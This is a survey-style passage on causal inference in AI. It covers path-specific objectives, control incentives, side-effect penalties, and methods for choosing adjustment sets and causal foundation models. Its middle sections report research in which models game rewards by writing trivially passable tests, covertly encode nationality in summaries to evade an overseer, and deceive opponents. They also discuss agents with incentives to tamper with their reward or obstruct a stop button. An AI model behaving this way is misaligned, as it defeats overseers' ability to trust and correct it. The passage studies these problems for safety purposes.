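Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts nonlinearly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even an exact match under interventions doesn't identify where the detailed model represents each coarse variable. Identifying this requires a constructive abstraction, which assigns a separate group of detailed variables to each coarse one.

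Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them find features that behave like the variable researchers were looking for, but do so by linking causally unrelated parts of a network. In one test, a more flexible kind of map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A network in which such a feature is found may still store the real variable nonlinearly.

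## Training objectives in which a variable is held fixed

People usually use causal inference to predict the effects of an action accurately. The designer of an AI system may instead reward the system according to a deliberately inaccurate prediction that holds some variable fixed even though the system's actions change it. The system then cannot raise its score by changing that variable.

### A recommender that changes its users' opinions

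*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Its designers want it to match users' interests without polarising them to get more clicks.

Suppose the system shows each user 100 posts and has two feeds to choose from. All users begin with moderate opinions, and the first few posts polarise some of them.

| Feed | Users it polarises | Clicks from a moderate user | Clicks from a polarised user |
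|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10% | 50 | 30 |
| Outrage | 70% | 40 | 80 |

The news feed gets 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48 clicks per user, and the outrage feed gets 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 80 = 68, so a system that maximises clicks chooses the outrage feed.

Suppose the designer instead scores both feeds using the opinions each user would have had under the news feed. The share of polarised users is then 10% for both. The news feed still scores 48, but the outrage feed scores only 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44, so the best policy is to show news. The outrage feed's earlier lead of 20 clicks came entirely from changing users' opinions.

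### Control incentives

Everitt and colleagues draw such problems as causal influence diagrams, causal graphs with special nodes for the agent's decisions and rewards. Here the feed affects opinions, and both the feed and opinions affect clicks.

Let U be the total reward and O the user's opinions. Write O_d for the opinions the user would have had if the agent had made decision d, and U_{O_d} for the reward if the agent acts as it actually does but opinions take the value O_d. This is a nested counterfactual, because the answer to one "what if" question supplies a value for another. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on O if there is a decision d such that, for every optimal policy,

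E[U_{O_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take account of what the agent has observed. In the example, the optimal policy earns 68 clicks. With the opinions that the news feed would have produced, it would earn 44, so the system has an incentive to control opinions.

The graph alone can also show whether a control incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a graph with a single decision, some choice of equations creates a control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The graph doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

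Clicks also lie on such a path, and the designers want the system to have an incentive to influence them. The users' original opinions do not lie on one, because the system cannot change them, even though it would get more reward from users who were already polarised when they arrived. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a related definition of intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph has such a path through that outcome.

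To remove the recommender's incentive to influence users' opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of each user's original opinions. The model predicts what the user would have clicked before the feed influenced them. One way to train it is on the clicks each post receives when the site offers it alone.

### Path-specific objectives

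Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. A path-specific effect is the difference an action makes when its influence travels only along chosen paths. On the other paths, variables respond as if the agent had taken a default action. If a is the action, ā the default and Z the variable that the agent should not exploit, the effect is

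E[U(a, Z(ā))] − E[U(ā, Z(ā))].

Both halves use the same noise terms, so they compare the same users. With news as the default, the outrage feed has a path-specific effect of 44 − 48 = −4 clicks. The 24-click difference between 44 and 68 comes through opinions. In a case this simple, the path-specific effect is the feed's natural direct effect, not its controlled direct effect.

An agent with a path-specific objective learns to maximise this quantity. Farquhar and colleagues intend such objectives for parts of the world they call delicate, meaning easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Their examples include political opinions, a market price that the law forbids traders to move deliberately, and the physical mechanism that computes the agent's reward.

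One example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent whose score is calculated as if the person stays on the path expects no reward from the short path, so it takes the long one. But the score uses the person's current position at each step, so if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

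This objective differs from a rule against touching the person, and the resulting behavior can look callous. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took advantage of the accident, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

### Planning in an edited world

A planning agent can use a similar method. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes agents that learn a model of the real world, plan in an edited copy of that model, and then carry out the chosen action in the real world.

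One of these agents makes paperclips, and people can replace its reward function through an input terminal. The current function gives one point per paperclip. The agent can make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step. If it plans with an accurate model, it enters the new function.

Holtman edits the planning world so that the reward function now in the terminal scores every future step. Entering a new function earns 0 points at this step and gives the agent no advantage later, so the agent makes paperclips instead. People can still correct the reward function, because the agent always plans with the one currently in the terminal.

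The agent is now indifferent to the signal from the terminal, but it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of scrap. A similar problem affects an agent whose planning world omits the effect of its stop button. It has no direct reason to guard the button, but if it plans to threaten people into making paperclips, blocking their access to the button might make the threat more effective. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive.

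### Baselines for side-effect penalties

Instead of making an agent indifferent to a variable, a designer can penalise it for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, relate this to the frame problem, since nobody can list everything that a robot carrying a box should leave alone. They subtract a general penalty from the reward at each step:

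reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state),

where β sets how much side effects matter. The baseline raises the same question as the default in a path-specific objective: what would the world have been like otherwise? They compare three answers, and each goes wrong in some case.

| Baseline | Situation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | A conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a hungry person | The agent takes the sushi away, because eating it would change the starting state for good |
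| The state if the agent had done nothing from the start | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from a belt that would break it | The agent saves the vase, collects the reward and puts it back to break |
| The state if the agent had done nothing at this step | The agent is driving on a winding road | The agent can spill coffee in the car without penalty, because doing nothing would have meant a crash |

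In the vase example, the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing. Saving the vase therefore counts as a side effect, and the agent is penalized at every later step until it breaks the vase. The third baseline avoids this by comparing only the latest action with inaction. This comparison alone would miss delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on the belt, so Krakovna and colleagues also simulate what would happen afterwards if the agent did nothing more.

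The experiments tested the first two situations with simple learning agents in small grid worlds. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. One of the distance measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. With this measure, the starting-state baseline scored 0 on the sushi task, while the other two baselines scored close to 1. On the vase task, the baseline of doing nothing from the start scored 0 when the measure also counted states that had become slower to reach. The baseline of doing nothing at this step performed well on both tasks.

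They describe the winding road case but did not test it. They suggest a better default for it, such as following the road, but acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define for every task.

### Changing the variable by accident

A path-specific objective holds opinions fixed only when calculating the score, so the recommender's actions can still change users' actual opinions. Suppose the recommender has a third option, a true-crime feed, that polarises 90% of users and would get 55 clicks from a moderate user and 35 from a polarised one. With news as the default, its score is 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 35 = 53, the highest of the three, but it would actually earn 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 35 = 37 clicks.

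The system with no incentive to polarise users now polarises 90% of them and gets fewer clicks than the ordinary system, which would have chosen outrage and polarised 70%.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that indifference is safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable because people already face influence from many directions. But they note that stability is much easier to disprove than to prove, and their own simulation disproves it under one set of assumptions.

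In that simulation, small neural networks recommended 10 types of article to 10 types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Over 100 runs, three versions of the path-specific objective all slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, then penalise unwanted changes. The penalty depends on how much more users like the recommended items than they would with "safe" preferences, such as their initial ones. In simulated tests, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on this measure than a short-sighted one, which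 scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

This penalty wouldn't lower the true-crime feed's score. With the news feed's effects as the safe shift, the penalty is 68 − 44 = 24 for outrage but 37 − 53 = −16 for true crime, because polarisation makes the true-crime feed's users click less. Subtracting the penalty in full from the real clicks gives 44 and 53, the same as the path-specific scores. A penalty of one click for each extra percentage point of polarised users would work better, leaving 8 for outrage and −43 for true crime, against 48 for news. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could use other measures of distance, but a direct penalty on polarisation treats any increase in it as bad, which is the kind of judgement that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

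### The default and the causal model

The choice of default can determine which feed scores higher. If a share h of users is polarised under the default, the news feed scores 50 − 20h and the outrage feed scores 40 + 40h, so the news feed scores higher only if h is below one sixth. A default that gives each user one of the two feeds at random polarises 40% of them, so the outrage feed scores 56 and the news feed 42.

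Random recommendations are a standard way to set the default value. Carroll and colleagues use them to approximate how preferences would change "naturally", and Farquhar and colleagues use them in one version of their objective. The other two versions use either a forecast of how the variable usually changes or its current value. The default value must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the variable.

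*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) questions whether people have original preferences that could serve as a default. It cites evidence that people form preferences partly by using technology, and that measuring a preference can change it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran would limit an AI system's influence by comparing it with a reference policy, but the right reference depends on the context.

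The designer also needs a correct causal model. In the two-feed example, the score of 44 depends on knowing that moderate users click on 40 outrage posts. If the outrage feed polarised everyone, the records would contain no moderate users on that feed. A prediction model could then fit the records perfectly while attributing all 80 clicks to the feed and none to users' opinions. The outrage feed would score 80 even with opinions held fixed, so the objective would reward polarisation again.

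When an AI makes several decisions in a row, even unlimited experiments generally can't determine the path-specific effect. Suppose a good feed makes someone use the site more, which brings clicks and also gradually changes their opinions. To compute the score, the designer needs to know how much that person would click as a heavy user with the opinions they would have developed as a light user. A simulator can run the same person both ways, but outside a simulator the designer has to rely on further assumptions.

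### Tests on deception and language models

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents on two small games. In the first, an agent that is strong 90% of the time either defends or retreats, and an opponent who can't see its strength decides whether to attack. The agent gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Always defending earns 2.9 points on average but deceives the opponent whenever the agent is weak. The honest policy, defending only when strong, earns 2.8. The agent learned the honest policy when trained with a path-specific objective that excluded its influence on the opponent.

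In the second game, the agent could earn points only by informing another player. The same objective removed that influence too, so the agent learned nothing. A different method checked each new policy and rejected deceptive ones. It found the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from and checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in small games.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related objective on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. MONA rewards a step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards the step for its effects on later rewards. They proved that this change removes the control incentive on later states and rewards, and they describe Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender as a special case.

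In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was higher than that of the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary. In the invented data, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed. MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

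The hidden signals returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of a decision made by a frozen copy of the model. Approval then depended on what the summary caused, so the model could again earn reward by encoding nationality.

MONA does not prevent a model from cheating within a single step, such as by writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers, and the model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. The model also won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. For these reasons, MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor in other ways.

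Removing an incentive from training does not guarantee that the model lacks the corresponding goal, since it may have acquired that goal another way. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the converse point that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. The graph test applies to policies that are optimal for the stated objective, but a trained language model's policy may not be optimal.

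## Finding an adjustment set from data without a causal graph

The criteria for choosing an adjustment set assume a known causal graph. A system with only a table of records must infer what it can about the graph from those records, and several graphs may fit them equally well.

### Three graphs that fit the hospital's records

In the drug example, the effect is +10 percentage points if severity influences who gets the drug, but −14 if "severity" is really a complication that the drug causes. The two graphs differ only in the direction of one arrow, and both imply the same two conditional independences:

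- Severity is independent of fever given the drug.
- The drug is independent of recovery given severity and fever.

Causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. If there are no hidden common causes, two graphs are Markov equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Here both graphs connect the same four pairs, and recovery is the only such collider in each. More records would measure the two independences more precisely but wouldn't show which graph is right, because both graphs imply them.

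A third graph is also equivalent. In it, the course of the fever influences who gets the drug, and the drug causes the complication. Gupta, Childers and Lipton (2023), in *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects*, describe how to list the possible effects without drawing every graph. Only the arrows next to the action matter, so the analyst tries each possible set of direct causes of the action and adjusts for it:

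| Direct causes of the drug | Adjust for | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Severity | +10 points |
| None | Nothing | −14 points |
| Fever | Fever | −24 points |

Severity and fever can't both be direct causes of the drug, because the drug would then be a collider, making them dependent given the drug. The hospital also knows that it records the course of the fever after deciding to treat, which rules out the last row but leaves both +10 and −14 possible.

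### How one more variable helps

Suppose the records also show which of two doctors was on duty, and the choice of doctor affects only who gets the drug. Each doctor sees 500 patients. Doctor 1 gives the drug to 60% of their patients, and doctor 2 gives it to 40%.

If severity influences treatment, the graph contains duty → drug ← severity. The drug is a collider on this path, so duty and severity are independent, and half of each doctor's patients are severe cases. If the drug causes the complication, the graph contains duty → drug → complication. The complication then appears in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of doctor 1's patients and 44% of doctor 2's. With 500 patients each, this 12-point gap would be easy to detect.

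This test assumes faithfulness, so it can fail when influences cancel. Suppose doctors now treat 62.5% of severe cases and 37.5% of mild ones. The drug's benefit still adds 10 points to the raw comparison, but confounding subtracts 0.25 × 0.4 = 10 points. Recovery is then 65% among both treated and untreated patients, so a search algorithm that relies on faithfulness would wrongly output that the drug has no effect.

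Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near cancellation causes the same problem in a finite sample. If doctors treated 60% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones, the raw difference would be 2 points. Chance typically produces differences of about 3 points in 1,000 records, so a test would probably miss the 2-point difference.

A cancellation can cause errors in one algorithm but not another. Gupta and colleagues compare two algorithms that search near the action and find cases in which only one gives the right set of possible effects. The analyst can combine the algorithms' results into a wider range, which contains the true effect if at least one algorithm's assumptions hold.

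### A test for a valid set

Doris Entner, Patrik Hoyer and Peter Spirtes proposed a way to find an adjustment set without first learning the graph, in *Data-driven covariate selection for nonparametric estimation of causal effects* (2013). It assumes that neither the action nor the outcome affects any of the other measured variables, which is called the pretreatment assumption. Hidden variables may exist. A set Z is valid if there is another measured variable W such that:

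1. W and the outcome are dependent given Z.
2. W and the outcome are independent given Z and the action.

In the drug example, the doctor on duty can serve as W. Suppose doctor 1 treats 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, while doctor 2 treats 70% and 10%. The table compares recovery among doctor 1's patients with recovery among doctor 2's, assuming that severity influences treatment.

| Set Z | Given Z | Given Z and the drug | Result |
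|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% and 64% | Treated: 60% and 55%; untreated: 75% and 70% | Fails |
| Severity | Severe: 49% and 47%; mild: 83% and 81% | No difference in any group | Passes |

The test's first condition means that some path connects W to the outcome. The second means that conditioning on the action blocks every such path, so they all run through the action. The action has no effects among the other variables, so the path from W must end with an arrow into the action. If a back-door path from the action to the outcome were still open given Z, the action would be a collider between W and that path. Conditioning on the action would then connect W to the outcome, which would violate the second condition, so Z must block every back-door path.

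The test can detect hidden confounding for the same reason. If an unrecorded trait affected both treatment and recovery, duty would still predict recovery among patients with the same severity and treatment, so the test would reject severity as an adjustment set. Without an assumption such as faithfulness, data can't establish that the measured variables include a valid set. Duty is useful for choosing an adjustment set even though it is an instrument, which VanderWeele advises leaving out of the set itself.

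The pretreatment assumption is essential because severity would still pass the test if it were a complication caused by the drug. Duty would predict recovery among patients with the same complication status, because duty affects treatment, which affects fever. Once the drug was also held fixed, duty would no longer predict recovery. An analyst who relied on the test would adjust for the complication and get +10 instead of the correct −14. W must not be an effect of the action either. A rash caused by the drug predicts recovery only because it indicates who took the drug, so with the rash as W, the raw comparison would pass even when severity confounds it.

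By a companion rule, the action has no effect on the outcome if the two are independent given some Z, or if some W is dependent on the action given Z but independent of the outcome given Z. In the second case, if the action did affect the outcome, W would also be associated with the outcome.

Entner and her co-authors proved that the two rules are sound, meaning that their conclusions are correct, and complete, meaning that if neither rule applies, no test of independence can settle the question. Both guarantees assume that the results of the independence tests are always correct. In the example, duty changes recovery by only 2 points within each severity group. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 16,000 records, but 1,000 are enough to show whether duty and severity are related.

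The search is also slow. With t variables, the number of steps grows in proportion to t × 2^t, which is about 21 million for 20 variables.

### Searching only near the action

A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once their values are known, makes it independent of all other measured variables. When there are no hidden variables, the blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The drug's blanket is duty, severity and fever, and recovery's is severity and fever.

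*Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under the pretreatment assumption, an analyst can look for Z in the outcome's blanket and for W in the action's blanket. The paper's method, LSAS, keeps the guarantees of the full search. But if the records include effects of the action, the outcome's blanket may contain only mediators, even when a valid adjustment set exists elsewhere.

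*Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the measured variables contain any valid adjustment set, the action's blanket contains one too. Their method therefore searches only the blanket. If there are 50 variables and the blanket has 8, the search covers 256 subsets instead of about 10¹⁵.

Their algorithm, LCS, first uses independence tests to learn the blanket and as many arrow directions near the action as it can. It then applies three rules in order:

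1. Look for a W and a Z in the blanket that pass the test described above, leaving out of Z anything that might be an effect of the action.
2. If there are none, but the tests have settled which of the variables next to the action are its effects, adjust for the action's direct causes and certain variables that may be direct causes.
3. Otherwise, look for evidence that the action has no effect.

The algorithm either finds an effect and a valid adjustment set for estimating it, finds that there is no effect, or reports that the answer can't be determined from the independences. Liu and colleagues state that it is sound and complete without the pretreatment assumption, even with hidden variables.

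The first rule seems to need a stronger condition. As stated, it excludes only known direct effects of the action from serving as W. Suppose the hospital's records contain the rash but not duty. Independence tests then can't show whether the rash is a cause or an effect of the drug, so the rule would accept the rash as W and return the raw −14, even if severity is a confounder. Excluding every variable that might be an effect of the action would prevent this.

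Liu and colleagues tested LCS on simulated data from random graphs with 20 to 50 variables, a tenth of them hidden, and from four standard benchmark networks with 20 to 76 variables. They used only linear relationships and averaged the results over 100 datasets. LCS had the lowest error on the random graphs and the lowest or nearly the lowest on the benchmarks. But every arrow had a positive strength between 0.5 and 1.5, so a positive causal path could never cancel out negative confounding, as it can in the drug example. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how LCS performs when faithfulness fails.

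They also used two real datasets. One covers 4,642 births in Pennsylvania, and earlier research suggests that smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight by 200 to 250 grams. The researchers deliberately added a variable that smoking affects to the 23 usual background variables, and the LCS estimate came closest to the expected range.

The other dataset has 2,936 records and concerns the effect of job training on the earnings of people who received it. A randomised experiment provides a reference value of $886 for this effect.

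| Method | Estimated effect | Independence tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full search with the Entner rules | $931 | 1,732 |
| LSAS | $989 | 176 |
| CEELS, a local search that can miss valid sets | $683 | 183 |
| LDP | −$13,598 | 61 |
| LCS | $855 | 303 |

LCS's estimate is only $14 closer to the reference value than the full search's, and such a small difference on one dataset doesn't show that LCS is more accurate. Its clearer advantage is that it needed less than a fifth as many tests. LDP's estimate shows that choosing variables automatically can produce a badly wrong result.

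### What other methods assume

*Local Discovery by Partitioning* (LDP; Maasch, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts the measured variables into eight groups by their relation to the action and the outcome, then uses the groups to build an adjustment set. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of variables, and on one benchmark Maasch and colleagues found LDP at least 1,300 times faster than the alternatives. LDP doesn't need the pretreatment assumption and can tolerate hidden confounding under a further condition, but it may fail to find a valid set when one exists.

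Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane (2026), in *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference*, assume that there are no hidden common causes. In return, their method, LOAD, finds the valid set with the lowest variance, the one that Henckel and her co-authors described for known graphs. It has four steps:

1. Test whether either of the two variables of interest causes the other.
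2. Check each neighbour of the action whose arrow direction is unknown. The effect is identifiable only if every such neighbour is independent of the outcome given the action and the neighbour's own direct causes.
3. Remove everything that might be an effect of the action, except the outcome.
4. Find the outcome's direct causes among the remaining variables. Apart from the action, these form the best set.

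In the hospital's original records, severity still predicts recovery given the drug, so it fails the check in step 2. LOAD would therefore return a list of possible adjustment sets.

On simulated data from a network of 223 yes-or-no variables, LOAD used about 3,000 independence tests, while PC, a standard algorithm that learns the whole graph, used 69,000. LOAD's effect estimates had the lowest error of any method tested, even though it almost never recovered the best adjustment set exactly, with an average score of 0.05 out of 1.

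LOAD works from data alone, but expert knowledge can supply arrow directions that the data do not determine. In the drug example, knowing that severity influences treatment is enough to determine the whole graph. Fever must then be an effect of the drug, because otherwise the drug would be a collider between severity and fever. Knowing only that the drug affects fever would leave both +10 and −14 possible.

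In *Knowledge-Informed Local Causal Discovery of Optimal Adjustment Sets*, Ahn, Leite and colleagues (2026) present b-LOAD, a version of LOAD that uses such known arrows at every step of its search. They proved that correct knowledge never makes an identifiable effect unidentifiable and sometimes makes an unidentifiable effect identifiable. In a dataset on protein signalling, LOAD found a valid set for none of 46 effects, while b-LOAD found one for 8 on average when given some of the true arrows next to the action or the outcome. In simulated gene networks, LOAD found valid sets for 26 of 3,404 effects and b-LOAD for 338, which still left about 90% without one. The arrows supplied in these tests came from the accepted graph, and the guarantees don't hold if an expert supplies wrong ones.

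*Finding Valid Adjustments under Non-ignorability with Minimal DAG Knowledge* (2021) presents another method, which requires knowing just one measured direct cause of the action, such as duty in the hospital's case.

All the methods so far assume a graph without loops. But background variables may influence one another in a loop, as when income affects lifestyle, lifestyle affects health, and health affects income. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar, 2026) proves that the local version of the Entner rules keeps its guarantees in this case if the equations have a unique solution and the pretreatment assumption holds. It also proves that the test for a valid set can fail if the action is part of a loop, for example if a treatment changes a symptom that in turn changes the treatment.

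| Method | Hidden common causes | Effects of the action among the background variables | Stated guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entner rules, LSAS | Allowed | Not allowed | Settles the question whenever independence tests can |
| Cycle-agnostic version | Allowed | Not allowed | The same, even with loops among background variables |
| LCS | Allowed | Allowed | The same, without loops |
| LDP | Allowed under a further condition | Allowed | Valid sets, but may miss some |
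| LOAD | Not allowed | Allowed | Lowest-variance set if the effect is identifiable |
| b-LOAD | Not allowed | Allowed | The same, for more effects, if the expert is right |

The hospital's choice depends on which assumption it trusts most. If timestamps show that every background variable came before treatment, the hospital has little to gain from LCS's weaker assumption. If it suspects an unrecorded confounder, such as immune strength, it shouldn't rely on LOAD, whose guarantee fails if one exists.

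### When the estimated graph is partly wrong

With limited data, the tests make mistakes and the estimated graph will contain errors. An adjustment set may still be valid if the errors are in arrows that don't matter to it. Hu and van der Pas (2025), in *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs*, look for sets that are valid in many plausible graphs. They assume that the analyst knows which variables are directly connected but not which way the arrows point. Their algorithm works as follows:

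1. Start from an estimated graph.
2. Move one randomly chosen variable to a different place in the causal order, keeping the action before the outcome, and redirect its arrows to match.
3. Accept or reject the new graph according to how well it fits the data.
4. Repeat, counting how often each candidate set is valid.

The tests used simulated graphs with 20 variables and only 100 data points each. The single estimated graph belonged to the right Markov equivalence class 6% of the time. When the algorithm was given the true connections, 77% of the sets it ranked highest were valid, compared with 50% for the best set in the single estimated graph. When it had to estimate the connections too, the figures were 62% and 47%. Considering many graphs helped, but more than a third of the chosen sets were still invalid in the second, more realistic test.

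Counting graphs can't identify the true graph among Markov equivalent ones. Hu and van der Pas give an example with three equivalent graphs. In the true one, the only valid set contains a single variable, but in the other two, adjusting for nothing is valid, so it gets two thirds of the support even with unlimited data. In the hospital's case, each of the three equivalent graphs requires a different set, so the count would reflect how often the algorithm visits each graph, not which one is true.

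### What experiments add

An experiment can distinguish graphs that are Markov equivalent because setting a variable removes the arrows into it and leaves the arrows out of it. If the hospital assigned the drug at random, the three graphs would predict different results:

| What influences the drug outside the experiment | Severe, treated and untreated | Fever goes, treated and untreated |
|---|---|---|
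| Severity | 50% and 50% | 75% and 25% |
| Neither severity nor fever | 80% and 20% | 75% and 25% |
| Fever | 80% and 20% | 50% and 50% |

A large enough experiment would also measure the drug's effect on recovery without an adjustment set, but reliably telling a recovery rate of 70% from one of 60% takes about 350 patients in each group. Finding out whether the drug changes severity takes far fewer. With 20 patients in each group, the hospital would expect about 16 treated and 4 untreated patients with the complication if the drug causes it, and about 10 in each group if it doesn't. The hospital could then use the 1,000 existing records to estimate the effect on recovery, provided there are no hidden confounders. Combining a small experiment with existing records is especially useful when the outcome takes years to appear but the background variables respond quickly.

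Learning a whole graph may also take few experiments if the analyst can randomise many variables at once. If the records already show which pairs are directly connected and there are no hidden common causes, the analyst can number the variables in binary, then randomise every variable whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, every variable whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in some experiment exactly one of them is randomised. If the two are directly connected, the arrow points away from the randomised variable when they remain dependent in that experiment, and towards it when they don't. Ten experiments are enough for 1,000 variables, since ten binary digits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different numbers.

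A hospital can't randomise age or the severity of an infection, so it could never run most of these experiments. But to estimate the effect of one action, it only needs to know the arrows into and out of that action, and a single experiment on the action can determine them.

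## Neural networks trained to predict the effects of actions

The search methods above return an adjustment set or report failure. A causal foundation model skips this step. It is a neural network pretrained on many simulated causal systems, and it estimates effects in a new dataset without retraining. A hospital would give it the table of past patients and a new patient's details, and it would forecast recovery with and without the drug. Nobody draws a graph, so if the forecasts are right, the network's calculations must somehow account for which variables to hold fixed.

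### Learning from simulated interventions

These networks build on TabPFN, a transformer that takes a whole table as input and predicts missing values in one column. Its developers trained it on simulated tables. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, added interventions to the simulations. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random structural causal model with up to 10 variables. Each equation takes a weighted sum of the variable's direct causes, applies a simple curve such as a square, and adds noise.
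2. Generate a table of passive data from the model.
3. Generate new cases, set the action from outside in each one, and compute the outcome.
4. Give the network the table, along with the background variables and the action for each new case. Then adjust the network's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the outcome that occurred.

The network never receives the graph. Training has to use simulations because real records never show what would have happened to the same person under the other action.

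In step 3, the simulation records a new case's background variables before it sets the action. If fever is a mediator, the query contains the fever before the intervention, and the fever then responds to the drug in the simulation. No query involves holding the later fever fixed, which removes part of the selection problem. But the table of past patients contains fever after treatment, so the network still has to infer which columns the drug changes.

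### What the training guarantees

Robertson and colleagues proved that this training minimises the average gap between the network's forecast and the true distribution of outcomes under the intervention. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible forecast is a weighted average over simulated systems g:

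P(y | do(a), x, table) = Σ_g P(y | do(a), x, g) P(g | table).

Here x stands for the new case's background variables. Each system's weight is proportional to how common it was in the simulations and how well it fits the table.

Suppose the simulations contain two kinds of system that fit the hospital's records equally well. In the first, severity influences treatment, and in the second, the drug causes a complication. If the two kinds are equally common, the ideal network forecasts (70 + 58)/2 = 64% recovery with the drug and (60 + 72)/2 = 66% without it. It therefore estimates an effect of −2 points, when the true effect is +10 in the first system and −14 in the second. If three quarters of the simulated systems were of the first kind, the estimate would be +4 points, and adding records from more patients would not change either estimate.

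The guarantee therefore applies only to the average error over the simulated systems, not to the error on a particular dataset or on real systems unlike the simulated ones.

### Do-PFN

Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card. Robertson and colleagues tested it on six kinds of causal system, with 100 simulated datasets for each:

| Case | What a correct answer requires |
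|---|---|
| Observed confounder | Adjust for it |
| Observed mediator | Let it respond to the action |
| Confounder and mediator | Adjust for the first and let the second respond |
| Back-door | Block the back-door path with an observed variable |
| Front-door | Use a mediator to get around a hidden confounder |
| Hidden confounder | Report a range, since the effect is not identifiable |

The paper prints the same equations for the back-door and front-door cases, and in them the action has no effect on the outcome. This looks like a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about what the two cases tested.

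The main control was a network called Dont-PFN, which trained on the same simulated systems but predicted only passive outcomes. Across the six cases, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN, TabPFN and a random forest did. In a further case, passive prediction was enough because the action was unrelated to the background variables, and the ordinary methods did about as well as Do-PFN. This suggests that Do-PFN's advantage comes from training on interventions.

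Robertson and colleagues also compared Do-PFN with two versions of DoWhy, a causal inference program, and gave both versions the true causal graph. On average, Do-PFN predicted outcomes better than one version and somewhat worse than the other, which infers each case's noise terms. Do-PFN matched the better version at estimating the difference between the two actions' effects on the outcome. It tended to predict outcomes that were too high by a similar amount under both actions, so the errors cancelled when one prediction was subtracted from the other. For example, if the true recovery rates are 70% and 60%, forecasts of 75% and 65% still give the correct difference of 10 percentage points.

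Do-PFN predicted outcomes least accurately when there was an observed mediator. Its predictions were also very uncertain in this case, which Robertson and colleagues attribute to how little besides the action varied in these systems. Most of the error cancelled out in the estimated effects. The weak result is still a concern because a mediator is the kind of variable that helps passive prediction but distorts a causal estimate.

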